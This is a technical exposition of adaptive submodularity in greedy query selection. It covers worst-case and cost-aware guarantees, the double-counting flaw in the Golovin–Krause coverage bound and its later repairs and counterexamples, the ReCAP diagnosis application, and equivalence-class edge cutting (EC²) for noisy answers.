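The result also gives some protection against a wrong prior, at least when f does not depend on the prior, as when f is the area that working sensors cover. If the learner's probability for each realization is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one, the learner is in effect following an approximate greedy policy with α = 1.5, which guarantees 49%.

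### Computing fewer gains and checking the result

A simple implementation recomputes the gain of every unasked query after every answer. Adaptive submodularity makes much of this work unnecessary, because an old gain is always an upper bound on the current one. The computer can keep the queries sorted by their last computed gains and recompute those gains starting with the largest. Once a query's updated gain is at least as large as every remaining old one, that query is the best choice. Michel Minoux proposed this *lazy evaluation* for sets in 1978.

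In the row of eight, suppose that the answer to "4 or 5?" is "4". The highest old gains are 0.47, for "3 or 4?" and "5 or 6?", and 0.375, for "2 or 3?" and "6 or 7?". When the computer updates these four, the gain of "3 or 4?" falls to 0.19, that of "2 or 3?" falls to 0.25, and the other two fall to 0. The remaining two questions had gains of only 0.22 at the start, so they cannot beat 0.25, and the computer selects "2 or 3?" without updating them.

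Lazy evaluation speeds up the computation more on larger problems. Golovin and Krause tested it on sensors that may fail, using data from 46 temperature sensors in a building and 357 traffic sensors along a California highway. It sped up the computation by a factor of about 3.5 to 7 on the temperature data and 30 to 38 on the traffic data.

The same gains also give an upper bound on the optimum. After any answers ψ, a policy that makes k more queries can add at most the sum of the k largest current gains. This bound is often much tighter than the general guarantee, and it applies whether or not the earlier queries were chosen greedily.

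With a budget of two questions in the row of eight, the greedy learner removes 0.75 of the probability and is left with two options. Only one question can separate them, with a gain of 0.125, and the others gain nothing. No two-question policy can therefore remove more than 0.875 on average, so the greedy learner achieves at least about 86% of the best value. The general theorem guarantees 75% for two questions, and the greedy learner actually achieves 100%.

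Such bounds from different stages of a run are each valid on average over the possible answers, but the smallest one in a particular run may fall below the true optimum. Golovin and Krause therefore averaged the bounds from all stages in their sensor experiments, and the result was still tighter than the worst-case guarantee.

### A treasure hunt without diminishing returns

If an objective is not adaptive submodular, there may be no efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee. Golovin and Krause prove this with a treasure hunt in which one of many locations holds a treasure worth 1. The learner also has many maps, only one of them genuine, and a puzzle whose solution identifies the genuine one. Each query reveals one bit of the puzzle, one bit of a map, or the contents of one location. Each map encodes a location so that a few of its bits reveal nothing about that location.

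A learner with unlimited computing power reads the whole puzzle, solves it, reads the genuine map and finds the treasure. A greedy learner never does this, because reading any single bit of the puzzle or of a map gives no immediate gain. It digs at one location after another and almost always runs out of queries before finding the treasure. The example violates adaptive submodularity because the gain from digging in the right place is tiny at the start and rises to 1 once the learner has read the right map.

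Looking further ahead does not rescue an efficient algorithm, because the puzzle involves a matrix calculation, the permanent, that is believed to be infeasible for large matrices. With n available queries, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best policy's, for any fixed ε above 0. This rests on a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to its second level. The result holds even though f is a simple sum for each fixed realization. It concerns the hardest objectives that lack the property, so a greedy policy may still do well on a particular one. (Later work gives weaker guarantees for objectives that are close to adaptive submodular.)

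### Guarantees for the worst case

All these results concern averages over the prior, and a policy with a high average value can still learn little about some people. Cuong, Lee and Ye proved a worst-case counterpart in *Near-optimal Adaptive Pool-based Active Learning with General Loss*. Their greedy learner asks the query that gains most, assuming each query will receive its least helpful answer. With k queries, its worst-case value is more than 63% of the best that any k-query policy can guarantee.

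The theorem requires f to be monotone and submodular for each fixed realization, and to depend only on the queries asked and the answers received. It does not require adaptive submodularity or, in general, a prior. The proof again compares the next greedy query with the best policy. Suppose the greedy learner's value is z short of what the best policy guarantees. If the best policy is then run from its start, and an adversary always gives the least helpful answer, the policy's k queries must add at least z in total, so at least one of them adds z/k or more. Because f is submodular for fixed answers, this query would guarantee at least as much if asked immediately, and the greedy query guarantees no less.

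The theorem may fail unless the worst case is taken over every combination of answers, including impossible ones. In the row of eight, only 8 of the 128 combinations of answers to the seven questions fit any ideal. The impossible combinations don't matter if f is the removed probability, because contradictory answers would rule out everything and so are never the worst case. For other objectives, including them can make the guarantee worthless. The identical coins satisfy the theorem's conditions, but every policy has a worst-case value of 0 because all the coins may show tails.

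Cuong and colleagues applied the theorem to a common rule called *least confidence*, which asks the query whose most likely answer has the lowest probability. In the worst case, this rule removes at least 63% as much probability as the best strategy does. They also showed that asking the query with the most uncertain answer, measured by entropy, has no such guarantee for maximizing the entropy of the whole sequence of answers. In their counterexample, many queries have very uncertain answers that reveal nothing about the true hypothesis, and the rule uses up its queries on them. Another query has a less uncertain answer but identifies the hypothesis, which gives access to a further set of valuable queries.

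Scoring questions by how much probability they remove treats all wrong hypotheses alike, although mistaking an ideal of 4 for 5 usually matters less than mistaking it for 8. Cuong and colleagues therefore weighted hypotheses by the loss from confusing them. The average-case version can fail to be adaptive submodular, but a version based on the total loss among all remaining pairs of hypotheses keeps the worst-case guarantee. They compared methods on seven standard classification datasets by accuracy averaged over the first 150 labels. The worst-case rule scored 77.8 out of 100, compared with 76.4 for removing the most probability and 73.6 for choosing examples at random.

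Unequal costs make the worst case harder. In *Adaptive Maximization of Pointwise Submodular Functions With Budget Constraint*, Cuong and Xu showed that either of two natural greedy rules can do arbitrarily badly. With a budget of 10, a rule that maximizes gain per unit of cost may choose a query that costs 1 and gains 2, leaving too little for one that costs 10 and gains 10. A rule that ignores costs may spend the whole budget on a query that gains 2, when ten queries that cost 1 and gain 1 each would have gained 10 in total.

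The better of the two rules achieves more than half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best worst-case value. But the learner generally cannot tell in advance which rule is better, and cannot take back the queries it makes while trying one. Cuong and Xu therefore suggest spending half the budget on each, which guarantees the same 32% relative to the best policy with half the budget. The average-case theorem with costs keeps its 63% by letting the policy randomize when the last query does not fit the budget. The policy asks that query with a probability equal to the share of its cost that the remaining budget covers.

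### The theorem in use: ReCAP

In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) apply the fixed-budget theorem to medical image diagnosis. A model first examines an image for findings a doctor would recognize, such as irregular streaks in a skin lesion, and labels each one present, absent or uncertain. ReCAP then queries these labels one at a time and bases its diagnosis on as few as possible. The labels may be wrong, but repeating a query always returns the same label, so the full list of labels can serve as the hidden realization.

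Each pair of possible cases with different diagnoses is weighted by the cases' probabilities, and the objective is the total weight of the pairs that the reports have separated. The weight still unseparated is p²G, where p is the probability of the reports seen so far and G is the probability that two diagnoses drawn independently from the current distribution differ. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues prove that the separated weight is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies. In practice, ReCAP estimates the gains with trained models. If every estimate is within ε of the true gain, the guaranteed value falls by at most 2kε.

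This objective can give credit to findings that are useful only in combination. Suppose that two findings are each present half the time, independently, and the patient is ill if exactly one is present. A report on the first finding gives no information about the diagnosis, so its information gain is 0, while the report on the second then gains 1 bit. Under ReCAP's objective, the unseparated weight falls from 0.5 to 0.125 after the first report and to 0 after the second. The gains are therefore 0.375 and 0.125, which diminish as the theorem requires, and the positive first gain gives the greedy learner a reason to request the first report.

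In simulations with such a pair among eight findings, greedy selection by information gain achieved only 37–66% of the maximum possible information gain for budgets of two to seven. ReCAP achieved the optimum of its own objective at every budget, but it was less accurate than information gain after a single query and lost its advantage when the paired findings had little or no joint effect.

On a dataset of knee X-rays with ten findings, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues could compute the best policy exactly. The greedy policy with exact gains stayed within 0.25% of the optimum at every budget, and ReCAP with its learned estimates achieved at least 98.9% of the optimum. Both policies did far better than the guaranteed 63%. Across five medical datasets, 9.6% of ReCAP's correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong report, compared with 27.1% for the strongest earlier method, and ReCAP's final explanations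 used 2.0 findings on average instead of 4.7.

The theorem does not explain that last difference. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues warn that it compares expected values at a fixed budget and does not directly bound the number of queries needed to reach a given level of certainty. It also does not cover ReCAP's early stopping or the final step that removes findings the diagnosis did not need.

The two aims can favour different policies even in the row of five. With two questions, GBS removes 0.705 of the probability on average, the most any policy can. The tree that identifies the ideal in the fewest questions on average removes only 0.66 with its first two. A bound on the number of questions therefore needs a separate theorem, whose original proof contained an error.

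## The bound on the number of questions: a flawed proof and its repair, 2010–2024

The fixed-target version of query selection is also called the *coverage problem*. The learner tries to reach a target Q with the fewest questions in expectation, or at the lowest expected cost. Q is the maximum value of f, which must be the same for every realization.

The bounds also depend on η, the smallest nonzero amount by which f can fall short of Q, so any value of f above Q − η must be Q itself. In the row of eight, f is the removed probability and Q is 7/8. Just before the end, when two options remain, f is 6/8, so η is 1/8. If f takes only whole-number values, η is 1.

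Golovin and Krause originally claimed that for adaptive submodular objectives, the greedy policy's expected cost is at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times the lowest possible. For the row of eight, this factor is 2.9. It applied to problems in which the learner always knows when f has reached Q, as in identification. For other problems, the factor was 1 + ln(Q/(δη)), where δ is the smallest probability of any realization.

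### Counting hypotheses twice

The proof bounds the greedy learner's cost for each small increase in f. Suppose that f has reached x on average over the remaining hypotheses. Running the best policy from its first question would raise f to Q, a gain of Q − x, at that policy's expected cost, C*. By adaptive submodularity, some single query has at least the same ratio of gain to cost, so the greedy learner's cost per unit of gain is at most C*/(Q − x). Integrating this bound from x = 0 to x = Q − η gives C* · ln(Q/η), and the remaining increase from Q − η to Q adds at most C* to the cost.

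The learner reaches x at different points in different branches of the tree, and the best policy's cost at each point depends on which hypotheses remain. The proof mistakenly treats the average of this cost over all the points as C*. The two are equal only if each hypothesis belongs to exactly one point.

Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, gave an example in which some hypotheses belong to two. The hypotheses are five equally likely diseases, and there are three tests. The greedy learner's first test separates diseases 1, 2 and 3 from 4 and 5. If the disease is 1, 2 or 3, the second test separates 2 from 1 and 3, and the third separates 1 from 3. The objective is 17/25 when three diseases remain, 22/25 when two remain, and 1 when one remains.

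For x = 23/25, the proof assigns each disease to the last point on its path where f is still below x. For disease 2, that point is the group {1, 2, 3}, because the next answer raises f to 1. For diseases 1 and 3, it is the pair {1, 3}. Both groups contain diseases 1 and 3, so the average counts them twice. If the best policy uses this same tree, C* is 2.4 tests, but the proof's sum is 3.6.

The greedy tree is optimal in this example because no yes-or-no tree with five leaves has a lower average depth. The example therefore refutes a step of the proof but not the theorem.

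Other researchers had already built on the claim. Nan and Saligrama were commenting on a diagnosis theorem by Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott that depended on it. The original constant for EC², a greedy rule for noisy answers, also depended on it. Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik used it repeatedly in *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2018), a paper dating back to 2013 on how to find out whether a logical formula is true when each input costs money to test.

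The 63% theorem does not use the faulty step, and neither does Golovin and Krause's bound on the worst-case number of questions. If the best policy always finishes within k questions, then after k · ln(Q/(δη)) greedy questions the expected shortfall is below δη. Any unfinished realization would add at least δη to the expected shortfall, so the learner must have finished in every realization. Allowing for rounding and unequal costs, the worst-case factor is 1 + ln(Q/(δη)), or about 14.8 for 1,000 equally likely hypotheses.

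### From a squared logarithm to a single one

Golovin and Krause posted a new proof in 2017. It assigns each hypothesis to the answer that takes f past x, which avoids the double counting. But the greedy learner chooses its query before that answer is known, while the proof calculates the best policy's gains after the answer is known. Allowing for this mismatch introduces a second logarithm, so the factor became (1 + ln(Q/η))². For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor rose from 7.9 to 62.5.

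The new theorem also added the condition that asking other queries first must not raise a query's expected gain, even when the comparison holds the learner's knowledge fixed. The original had already required that no possible answer, however rare, lower the expected value of f. GBS satisfies both conditions, but Golovin and Krause left open whether the added one was necessary and whether a single logarithm would suffice.

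Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, proved a bound with a single logarithm and without either of these conditions. If n queries are available and each costs 1, the greedy policy asks on average at most

(C* + 1) · ln(nQ/η) + 1 questions.

Their proof first stops the greedy learner once every remaining gain is below some threshold. They set the threshold so that the learner asks (C* + 1) · ln(nQ/η) questions on average before stopping. An argument like the one for a fixed budget then shows that the expected shortfall is at most η/n. Any unfinished run falls short by at least η, so at most a fraction 1/n of runs are unfinished. Even if the learner asks all n queries in those runs, the average rises by at most one question.

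The drawback is that the bound depends on n, so adding useless queries raises it even though the greedy learner would never ask them. In the row of eight, the bound is 16.6 questions, but only seven exist.

Esfandiari and colleagues also corrected a claim about lower targets. Golovin and Krause had suggested that a learner with a target below Q could cap f at that target and apply the same theorem. Capping preserves submodularity for sets, but it can destroy adaptive submodularity. Suppose a query is equally likely to be of two kinds. The first kind is always worth 1, and the second is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Another query, worth nothing itself, reveals the kind. Without a cap, the original query's expected gain is 1 whichever kind is revealed. If f is capped at 1, the expected gain is 0.55 at the start and rises to 1 if the query is revealed to be of the first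 kind.

When the answers to different queries are independent, as with sensors that fail independently, the original claim is true. Deshpande and colleagues had a separate bound for this case, 2 · (1 + ln P) for queries with two possible answers, where P is the most that one query can add. Work by Im and colleagues implied another bound, 56 · (1 + ln(Q/η)). In 2021 Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy, in *A Tight Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, proved the factor 1 + ln(Q/η) itself. For whole-number objectives they proved a slightly smaller factor, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/Q. With six rooms to cover, these factors are 2.79 and 2.45.

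Set cover is a special case, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln Q for any fixed ε > 0. The theorem also supports Deshpande and colleagues' results on logical formulas, where the inputs are independent, but it does not help with identification, where every answer depends on the same hidden hypothesis.

### A proof through unfinished runs

Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a factor of

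4 · (1 + ln(Q/η))

for dependent answers and unequal costs. Their theorem assumes that f depends only on the queries asked and the answers received, and that no answer lowers it.

The proof uses the probability that a policy is still unfinished after each number of questions, starting from zero. These probabilities add up to the expected number of questions. In the row of five, GBS is always unfinished after zero questions and after one, and is unfinished after two with probability 0.3, so the average is 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3.

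Let a(t) be the probability that the greedy policy is unfinished after t questions, o(t) the same probability for the best policy, and L = 1 + ln(Q/η). The score of each greedy question is the fraction of the remaining gap Q − f that it is expected to close.

The scores in any run add up to at most ln(Q/η) + 1. The gap starts at Q and stays at or above η until it reaches zero, so the fractions closed before the last question add up to at most ln(Q/η). The last question closes the whole remaining gap, which adds a fraction of 1. Only runs that are unfinished at time t can add to the score afterwards, so the expected total from t onwards is at most L · a(t).

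But while the greedy learner lags far behind the best policy, its scores must be high. With probability at least a(t) − o(t/(2L)), the greedy learner is unfinished at time t but the best policy, cut off after t/(2L) questions, would have finished. In that case, running the shortened policy from time t would close the whole gap within t/(2L) questions. By adaptive submodularity, the expected score at time t is therefore at least 2L/t times this probability.

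Treating time as continuous and combining the two bounds gives

L · a(t) ≥ ∫ₜ^∞ (2L/s) · [a(s) − o(s/(2L))] ds.

Integrating over all t gives L · G on the left, where G is the greedy policy's expected number of questions. On the right, each later time s appears for every t from 0 to s, which cancels the 1/s. Stretching the time axis of o by 2L multiplies its integral by 2L, so the right side is 2L · (G − 2L · C*). Dividing by L gives G ≥ 2G − 4L · C*, so G ≤ 4L · C*.

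The constant 4 comes from the choice of cut-off. Stopping the best policy at t/(βL) instead gives a constant of β²/(β − 1), which is smallest at β = 2.

The same method also limits the risk of very long runs. Suppose one policy costs 1 with probability 0.999 and 1,000 otherwise, while another always costs 10. The first has the lower average cost, about 2, but its average squared cost is about 1,001, compared with 100 for the second. For any p ≥ 1, Al-Thani and colleagues bound the greedy policy's average p-th power of cost by (p + 1)^(p+1) · L^p times the lowest possible average. For squared costs the factor is 27L². The same greedy policy satisfies the bound for every p, so the user doesn't have to choose p beforehand.

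Al-Thani and colleagues also tested the greedy policy on a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms. They made five versions by filling in unknown symptoms at random, and each had about 400 toxins after they removed duplicates. The average number of tests was within 0.03% of a lower bound that holds for any tree, although the theorem guarantees only a factor of about 28. With only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, the average was still at most 1.04 times the lower bound, and the average squared cost was at most 1.09 times its lower bound.

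### A counterexample with four queries

Harris and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* that the squared bound is false. Had it been true, it would still have been useful in small problems, because it is smaller than the bound with the factor of 4 when Q/η is below about 20.

Their example amounts to four hidden switches, each independently off with probability p, and four queries:

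| Query | Answer is "yes" if | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| a | switch 1 or 2 is on | 1 |
| b | switch 3 or 4 is on | 1 |
| c | switch 1 or 3 is on | 1 |
| d | always | 1/(1 − p) |

The learner needs a single "yes", so f is 0 before the first one and 1 afterwards, and both Q and η are 1. The objective is adaptive submodular because a "no" only reveals that certain switches are off, which never makes another query more likely to succeed.

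At p = 0.7221, each of a, b and c succeeds with probability 0.479. Query d costs 3.60, so it offers only 0.278 per unit of cost. The best policy asks a, then b, then d, stopping at the first "yes". Since a and b have no switch in common, b keeps its full chance of success after a fails. The expected cost is

1 + p² + p⁴/(1 − p) ≈ 2.50.

For the greedy learner, a, b and c are tied at first, and a tiny discount on c would make it choose c. If c fails, switches 1 and 3 are off, so a and b each depend on just one switch and succeed with probability 0.278. They now tie with d, and another tiny price change makes the learner ask both before d. The expected cost is

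1 + p² + p³ + p⁴/(1 − p) ≈ 2.88,

or 1.15 times the optimum. Query c looks as good as the others, but its failure spoils both a and b.

Since ln(1) is 0, the original bound and the squared bound both imply that the greedy policy is optimal here. The 2017 proof relies on every positive expected gain being at least η, which is 1 in this example, but b has an expected gain of 0.278 after c fails. This does not affect the weaker squared bound that includes δ.

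The counterexample works only with unequal costs. If all costs were equal and Q were 1, some query would be certain to succeed once the others had failed. By adaptive submodularity, it would also be certain to succeed at the start, so the greedy learner would ask it first. The counterexample therefore does not refute the squared bound for equal costs, although the faulty step leaves that version without a sound proof.

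Harris and Nagarajan used a computer search to find an example with more switches and queries that has a ratio of 1.3. For Q = η = 1, the best possible guarantee for the greedy policy therefore lies between 1.3 and 4, and no later result appears to have narrowed this range. For large Q, the example does not rule out a bound such as 2 + ln Q.

The constant 4 is tight for a related problem, in which a learner with several objectives minimizes the sum of their completion times. That problem includes min-sum set cover, where guaranteeing an approximation factor below 4 is NP-hard. So proving a smaller constant for a single objective would require an argument that does not extend to several.

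### What holds for GBS

Most of the guarantees for GBS never depended on the flawed theorem, because their authors had analysed decision trees directly:

| Prior and costs | Factor for GBS | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equal priors, equal costs, yes-or-no questions | 1 + ln(n) | Direct proof, Adler and Heeringa |
| Equal priors, any costs | 4 · (1 + ln(n − 1)) | Coverage theorem, Al-Thani and colleagues |
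| Any prior, equal costs, yes-or-no questions | 4 · ln(1/p_min) | Direct proof, Dasgupta |
| Any prior, any costs | 12 · ln(1/p_min) | Direct proof, Guillory and Bilmes |

The repaired coverage theorem improves on the direct bounds when hypotheses have equal priors but queries have unequal costs. The previous factor in that case was 12 · ln(n), where n is the number of hypotheses.

Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem does not cover unequal priors. When GBS finishes, it has removed all the probability except the true hypothesis's, so the final value of f varies between hypotheses. Golovin and Krause gave every hypothesis the same target by adding the true hypothesis's own probability to f, which makes Q equal to 1. But f then depends on something the learner has not observed, which Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem does not allow.

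With this change, the shortfall is the total probability of the wrong hypotheses that remain. It can be as small as p_min, so η is p_min and ln(Q/η) becomes ln(1/p_min). The original theorem would have given GBS a factor of 1 + ln(1/p_min), well below Dasgupta's factor when p_min is small. Harris and Nagarajan's example is not an identification problem, so it does not rule out that factor for GBS.

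In the problem with 100 coloured pairs, the rarest hypotheses have a probability of 2^−101, so 1 + ln(1/p_min) is about 71. GBS asks 18.7 times as many questions as the best tree, which is far below 71 but well above 1 + ln(201), or 6.3, the factor that would apply if all 201 hypotheses were equally likely.

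## Noisy answers and equivalence-class edge cutting, 2010

The guarantees for GBS hold only for error-free answers. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, extended the same theory to noisy answers. They treated the errors as part of the unknown, which turns the problem into an error-free one with many more hypotheses. The learner only has to find the right group of hypotheses, but GBS can be very bad at that, so they also proposed a new greedy rule.

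### Noise as extra hypotheses

Suppose a person's ideal in the row of eight is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 7, and exactly one of their answers to the seven questions would be wrong. Each answer is equally likely to be the wrong one. Golovin and colleagues would make seven copies of each hypothesis, one for each answer that could be wrong, and divide the hypothesis's probability equally among them. Each of the 21 copies predicts every answer with certainty, so an answer again rules out every copy that contradicts it.

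This works because any two of the three ideals differ in at least three answers, so copies of different ideals never agree on all seven questions. Ideals of 3 and 5 would differ in only two answers, and one error in each could make their answers identical.

If the person picks 1 in "1 or 2?" and 2 in "2 or 3?", the ideal must be 1, since otherwise both answers would be wrong. Five copies remain, one for each question not yet asked, but the learner can stop because all five belong to the same ideal. A policy that works this way needs 3.6 questions on average. Identifying the exact copy would take at least log₂(21), or about 4.4, questions.

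*Equivalence-class determination* is the general version of this task. The hypotheses fall into groups, called equivalence classes, and the learner stops once all remaining hypotheses are in the same class. Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott extended GBS to this problem at about the same time.

The construction allows any set of noise patterns, so the errors in different answers may be related. For example, a disease may produce different combinations of symptoms in different patients, and the construction makes one copy of the disease for each combination. A noise pattern fixes the answer to every query in advance, so repeating a query gives no new information.

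### Grouping answers by decision

Even a full set of answers often leaves some doubt about the hypothesis. In the row of eight with logistic noise, option 1 has only a 63% probability of being the ideal even if all seven answers point to it.

In such cases Golovin and colleagues group the possible full lists of answers into classes by the best decision for each list. Each decision has some loss under each hypothesis, and the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss given the answers. If the decision is which option to recommend, all the lists that make option 1 the best guess form one class, including the list in which every answer points to option 1. The learner can stop as soon as the answers to the remaining questions could no longer change the recommendation.

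The learner therefore makes the same decision as someone who had asked every question, but that decision may be wrong. In the row of eight with logistic noise, the best guess after all seven answers is right only about 42% of the time.

### Why GBS fails

Golovin and colleagues give an example in which GBS does badly because it ignores the classes. With n = 100 equally likely hypotheses, the learner only needs to know whether hypothesis 100 is the true one, so the other 99 form a single class. Each hypothesis has a query that tests whether it is the true one.

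The best policy needs only one query, the one for hypothesis 100. But every query separates one hypothesis from the other 99, so GBS scores them all equally. If it breaks ties in numerical order, it queries hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on until it gets a "yes" or has only hypothesis 100 and one other left to separate, which takes about 50 queries on average. Breaking ties at random would still take about 34. Making hypothesis 100 very slightly less likely than the others would put its query last without relying on tie-breaking.

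One remedy is to measure information gain about the class instead of the hypothesis. The query about hypothesis 100 then gains 0.081 bits, and any other query gains only about 0.00015 bits, so the greedy learner asks about hypothesis 100 first.

Another class-aware rule maximizes the *value of information*, which is how much one more answer is expected to reduce the loss of the best decision. If the loss is 1 for naming the wrong class and 0 otherwise, this is the expected increase in the probability that the learner's best guess is right. The query about hypothesis 100 raises that probability from 0.99 to 1, and no other query raises it.

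### Why information gain and value of information fail

Both class-aware rules fail in another of Golovin and colleagues' examples. In one version, the learner must find which of 64 equally likely options a person has in mind. The person answers using two buttons, and there is a 50% chance that the buttons are swapped, which reverses every answer. Each option therefore forms a class of two hypotheses, one for each state of the buttons, for 128 hypotheses in all.

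A control question reveals whether the device's buttons are swapped. Six other questions each split the options in half, like the digits of a binary number, but the person answers them on the device. The learner can also ask aloud about one option at a time ("is it option 1?") and get a reliable answer.

Asking the control question and then the six halving questions always finds the option in seven questions. No policy can average fewer than six, because identifying one of 64 equally likely options takes six bits.

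A greedy learner that scores questions by information gain about the option never starts this way, because the control question has zero gain, and so does a halving question until the learner knows the state of the buttons. The learner instead asks "Is it option 1?", which gains 0.12 bits. After a "no", the same comparison applies to the 63 remaining options, so the learner goes through them one by one, taking about 32 questions on average. Scoring questions by value of information leads to the same sequence, because "Is it option 1?" raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/64 to 2/64, while the control question and the halving questions do not raise it.

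The cause is *complementarity*, meaning that the queries gain more together than separately. The control question and the halving questions gain nothing on their own, but all seven together gain six bits. A rule that scores each query by its immediate effect on the class probabilities assigns no value to the first query in such a combination.

Golovin and colleagues proved that any greedy rule that depends only on the class probabilities after the next answer needs at least n/(4 · log₂(n)) times as many questions as the best policy here, where n is the number of hypotheses. The factor is about 4.6 for 128 hypotheses and 47 for 2,048. Their proof also includes an unlimited supply of useless queries, so that a rule that scores all queries with no immediate effect equally cannot find the control question by luck.

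### Cutting edges between classes

Equivalence-class edge cutting, or EC², avoids both failures. It draws an edge between every two hypotheses that belong to different classes. The edge between h and h′ has the weight

w(h, h′) = P(h) · P(h′),

where P is the prior. An answer *cuts* an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. Once every edge has been cut, all the remaining hypotheses are in one class. EC² always picks the query that is expected to cut the most additional weight per unit of cost. Golovin and colleagues took the idea of edges from later work by Dasgupta, who had drawn them between all pairs of hypotheses.

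In the example with 100 hypotheses, 99 edges join hypothesis 100 to the others, each with a weight of 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.0001. The query about hypothesis 100 cuts all of these edges whatever the answer, because a "yes" rules out the other 99 hypotheses and a "no" rules out hypothesis 100. Its gain is therefore their total weight, 0.0099.

A query about any other hypothesis cuts all 99 edges if the answer is "yes", which has probability 0.01. If the answer is "no", it cuts only one. Its expected gain is

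0.01 × 0.0099 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002,

so EC² chooses the decisive query by a factor of 50.

In the example with the swapped buttons, the edges have a total weight of 0.492. The control question rules out half of the 128 hypotheses, leaving one per option, and reduces the uncut weight to 0.123, a gain of 0.369. Each halving question has the same gain, while "Is it option 1?" gains only 0.023. EC² therefore starts with the control question or a halving question. Every later question also halves the number of hypotheses, so EC² needs seven questions in total.

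| Greedy rule | Average questions, one hypothesis against 99 | Average questions, 64 options with swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|
| GBS | about 50 | 7 |
| Information gain about the class | 1 | about 32 |
| Value of information | 1 | about 32 |
| EC² | 1 | 7 |

GBS does well in the button example because it counts every hypothesis it rules out, including those that differ only in the state of the buttons. EC² also counts these hypotheses, but only if they still have edges to hypotheses in other classes. ReCAP, the medical diagnosis method from 2026, uses the same edge weights as EC².

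### Why the gains diminish

EC² has a guarantee because the weight of the cut edges is adaptive submodular. The proof first assumes that all hypotheses are equally likely, so that edges can be counted. It then extends to any prior with rational probabilities by splitting each hypothesis into equally likely copies within its class.

If two hypotheses predict different answers to a query, the query always cuts the edge between them. If they predict the same answer, it cuts the edge only if the person gives a different one. The expected gain therefore depends only on how many remaining hypotheses in each class predict each answer.

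Further answers can only lower these numbers, so it is enough to show that adding a hypothesis to the version space never lowers a query's gain. This is not obvious, because a new hypothesis that predicts "yes" makes "yes" more likely, which lowers the chance of cutting existing edges between hypotheses that predict "yes".

The edges of the new hypothesis make up for this loss. Let n be the number of remaining hypotheses, y the number that predict "yes", and z the number of those that lie outside the new hypothesis's class. Every existing edge between two "yes" hypotheses has at least one end outside that class, so there are at most y · z such edges. The chance of cutting each one falls by about (n − y)/n², for a total loss of at most

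y · z · (n − y)/n².

The new hypothesis also adds z edges to other "yes" hypotheses, and the query cuts each of these with probability about (n − y)/n. That adds z · (n − y)/n to the gain, and this increase is at least as large as the loss because y is at most n. Golovin and colleagues make the argument exact by treating the numbers as continuous and taking derivatives.

### Computing the gains

Checking every edge would be slow, since 10,000 hypotheses can have almost 50 million edges. But the uncut weight depends only on the total remaining probability of each class. If these totals are β₁, β₂ and so on, the uncut weight is

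½ · [(β₁ + β₂ + …)² − (β₁² + β₂² + …)].

The first square counts all pairs of hypotheses, and the other squares subtract the pairs within each class. In the example with 100 hypotheses, the class totals start at 0.99 and 0.01, so the uncut weight is 0.0099. After a "no" to the query about hypothesis 1, the totals are 0.98 and 0.01, and the uncut weight is 0.0098.

For each query, the computer goes through the hypotheses once and adds each one's probability to the total for its class and predicted answer, so the work per query grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of hypotheses. Lazy evaluation can save more time.

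### The bound after the repair

Golovin and colleagues proved that the expected cost of EC² is at most

2 · ln(1/p_min) + 1

times the lowest possible, where p_min counts each noisy copy as a separate hypothesis. They obtained this from the original coverage theorem's factor of 1 + ln(Q/η). Here Q is the total weight of the edges, which is at most 1. The smallest possible shortfall, η, is at least p_min², because each edge's weight is the product of two probabilities.

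The flaw in the coverage theorem's proof also leaves this bound unproved, and Harris and Nagarajan's counterexample shows that the squared bound cannot replace it in general.

The repaired theorem by Al-Thani and colleagues does apply to EC². The weight of the cut edges depends only on the queries asked and the answers received, and no answer can restore a cut edge. The final weight is also the same for every true hypothesis, because the learner must always cut all the edges. Putting the same values of Q and η into the repaired theorem gives a factor of

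4 · (1 + ln(Q/η)) ≤ 4 + 8 · ln(1/p_min).

For 100 equally likely hypotheses, the factor rises from 10.2 to 40.8. In the example with one hypothesis against 99, using the exact values of Q and η lowers the factor to 22.4, although EC² is optimal in that example.

If every hypothesis is its own class, EC² becomes a rule for ordinary identification. The repaired bound then holds for any prior and any costs, whereas the same theorem could not give such a general bound for GBS. When p_min is below about 0.37, the factor is also smaller than the 12 · ln(1/p_min) that Guillory and Bilmes proved for GBS.

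Noise can make p_min extremely small. In the row of eight with logistic noise, the least likely combination is an ideal with all seven answers wrong, which has a probability of about 0.00001. The repaired factor is then about 94, which is useless with only seven questions available. If all queries cost the same, Golovin and colleagues remove the dependence on p_min by modifying the prior, as Kosaraju and colleagues had done for GBS. The factor is then on the order of the logarithm of the number of hypotheses plus the logarithm of the number of noise patterns, and the repair changes only the constant.

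### EffECXtive, a faster approximation

If each of 30 answers can be wrong independently, there are more than a billion noise patterns, and EC² can no longer keep a list of all the copies. Golovin and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation called EffECXtive, which keeps track only of the probability of each original hypothesis. It picks the query with the largest expected fall in

1 − (P(h₁)² + P(h₂)² + …),

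where the probabilities take into account all answers so far. This quantity rises and falls with *Rényi entropy* of order 2, an alternative to Shannon entropy, so EffECXtive is in effect greedy information gain with a different measure of uncertainty.

The EffECXtive approximation starts from the total edge weight when a full set of answers would always identify the hypothesis. But EC² also multiplies the current weight by the squared probability of the answers so far, a factor EffECXtive leaves out.

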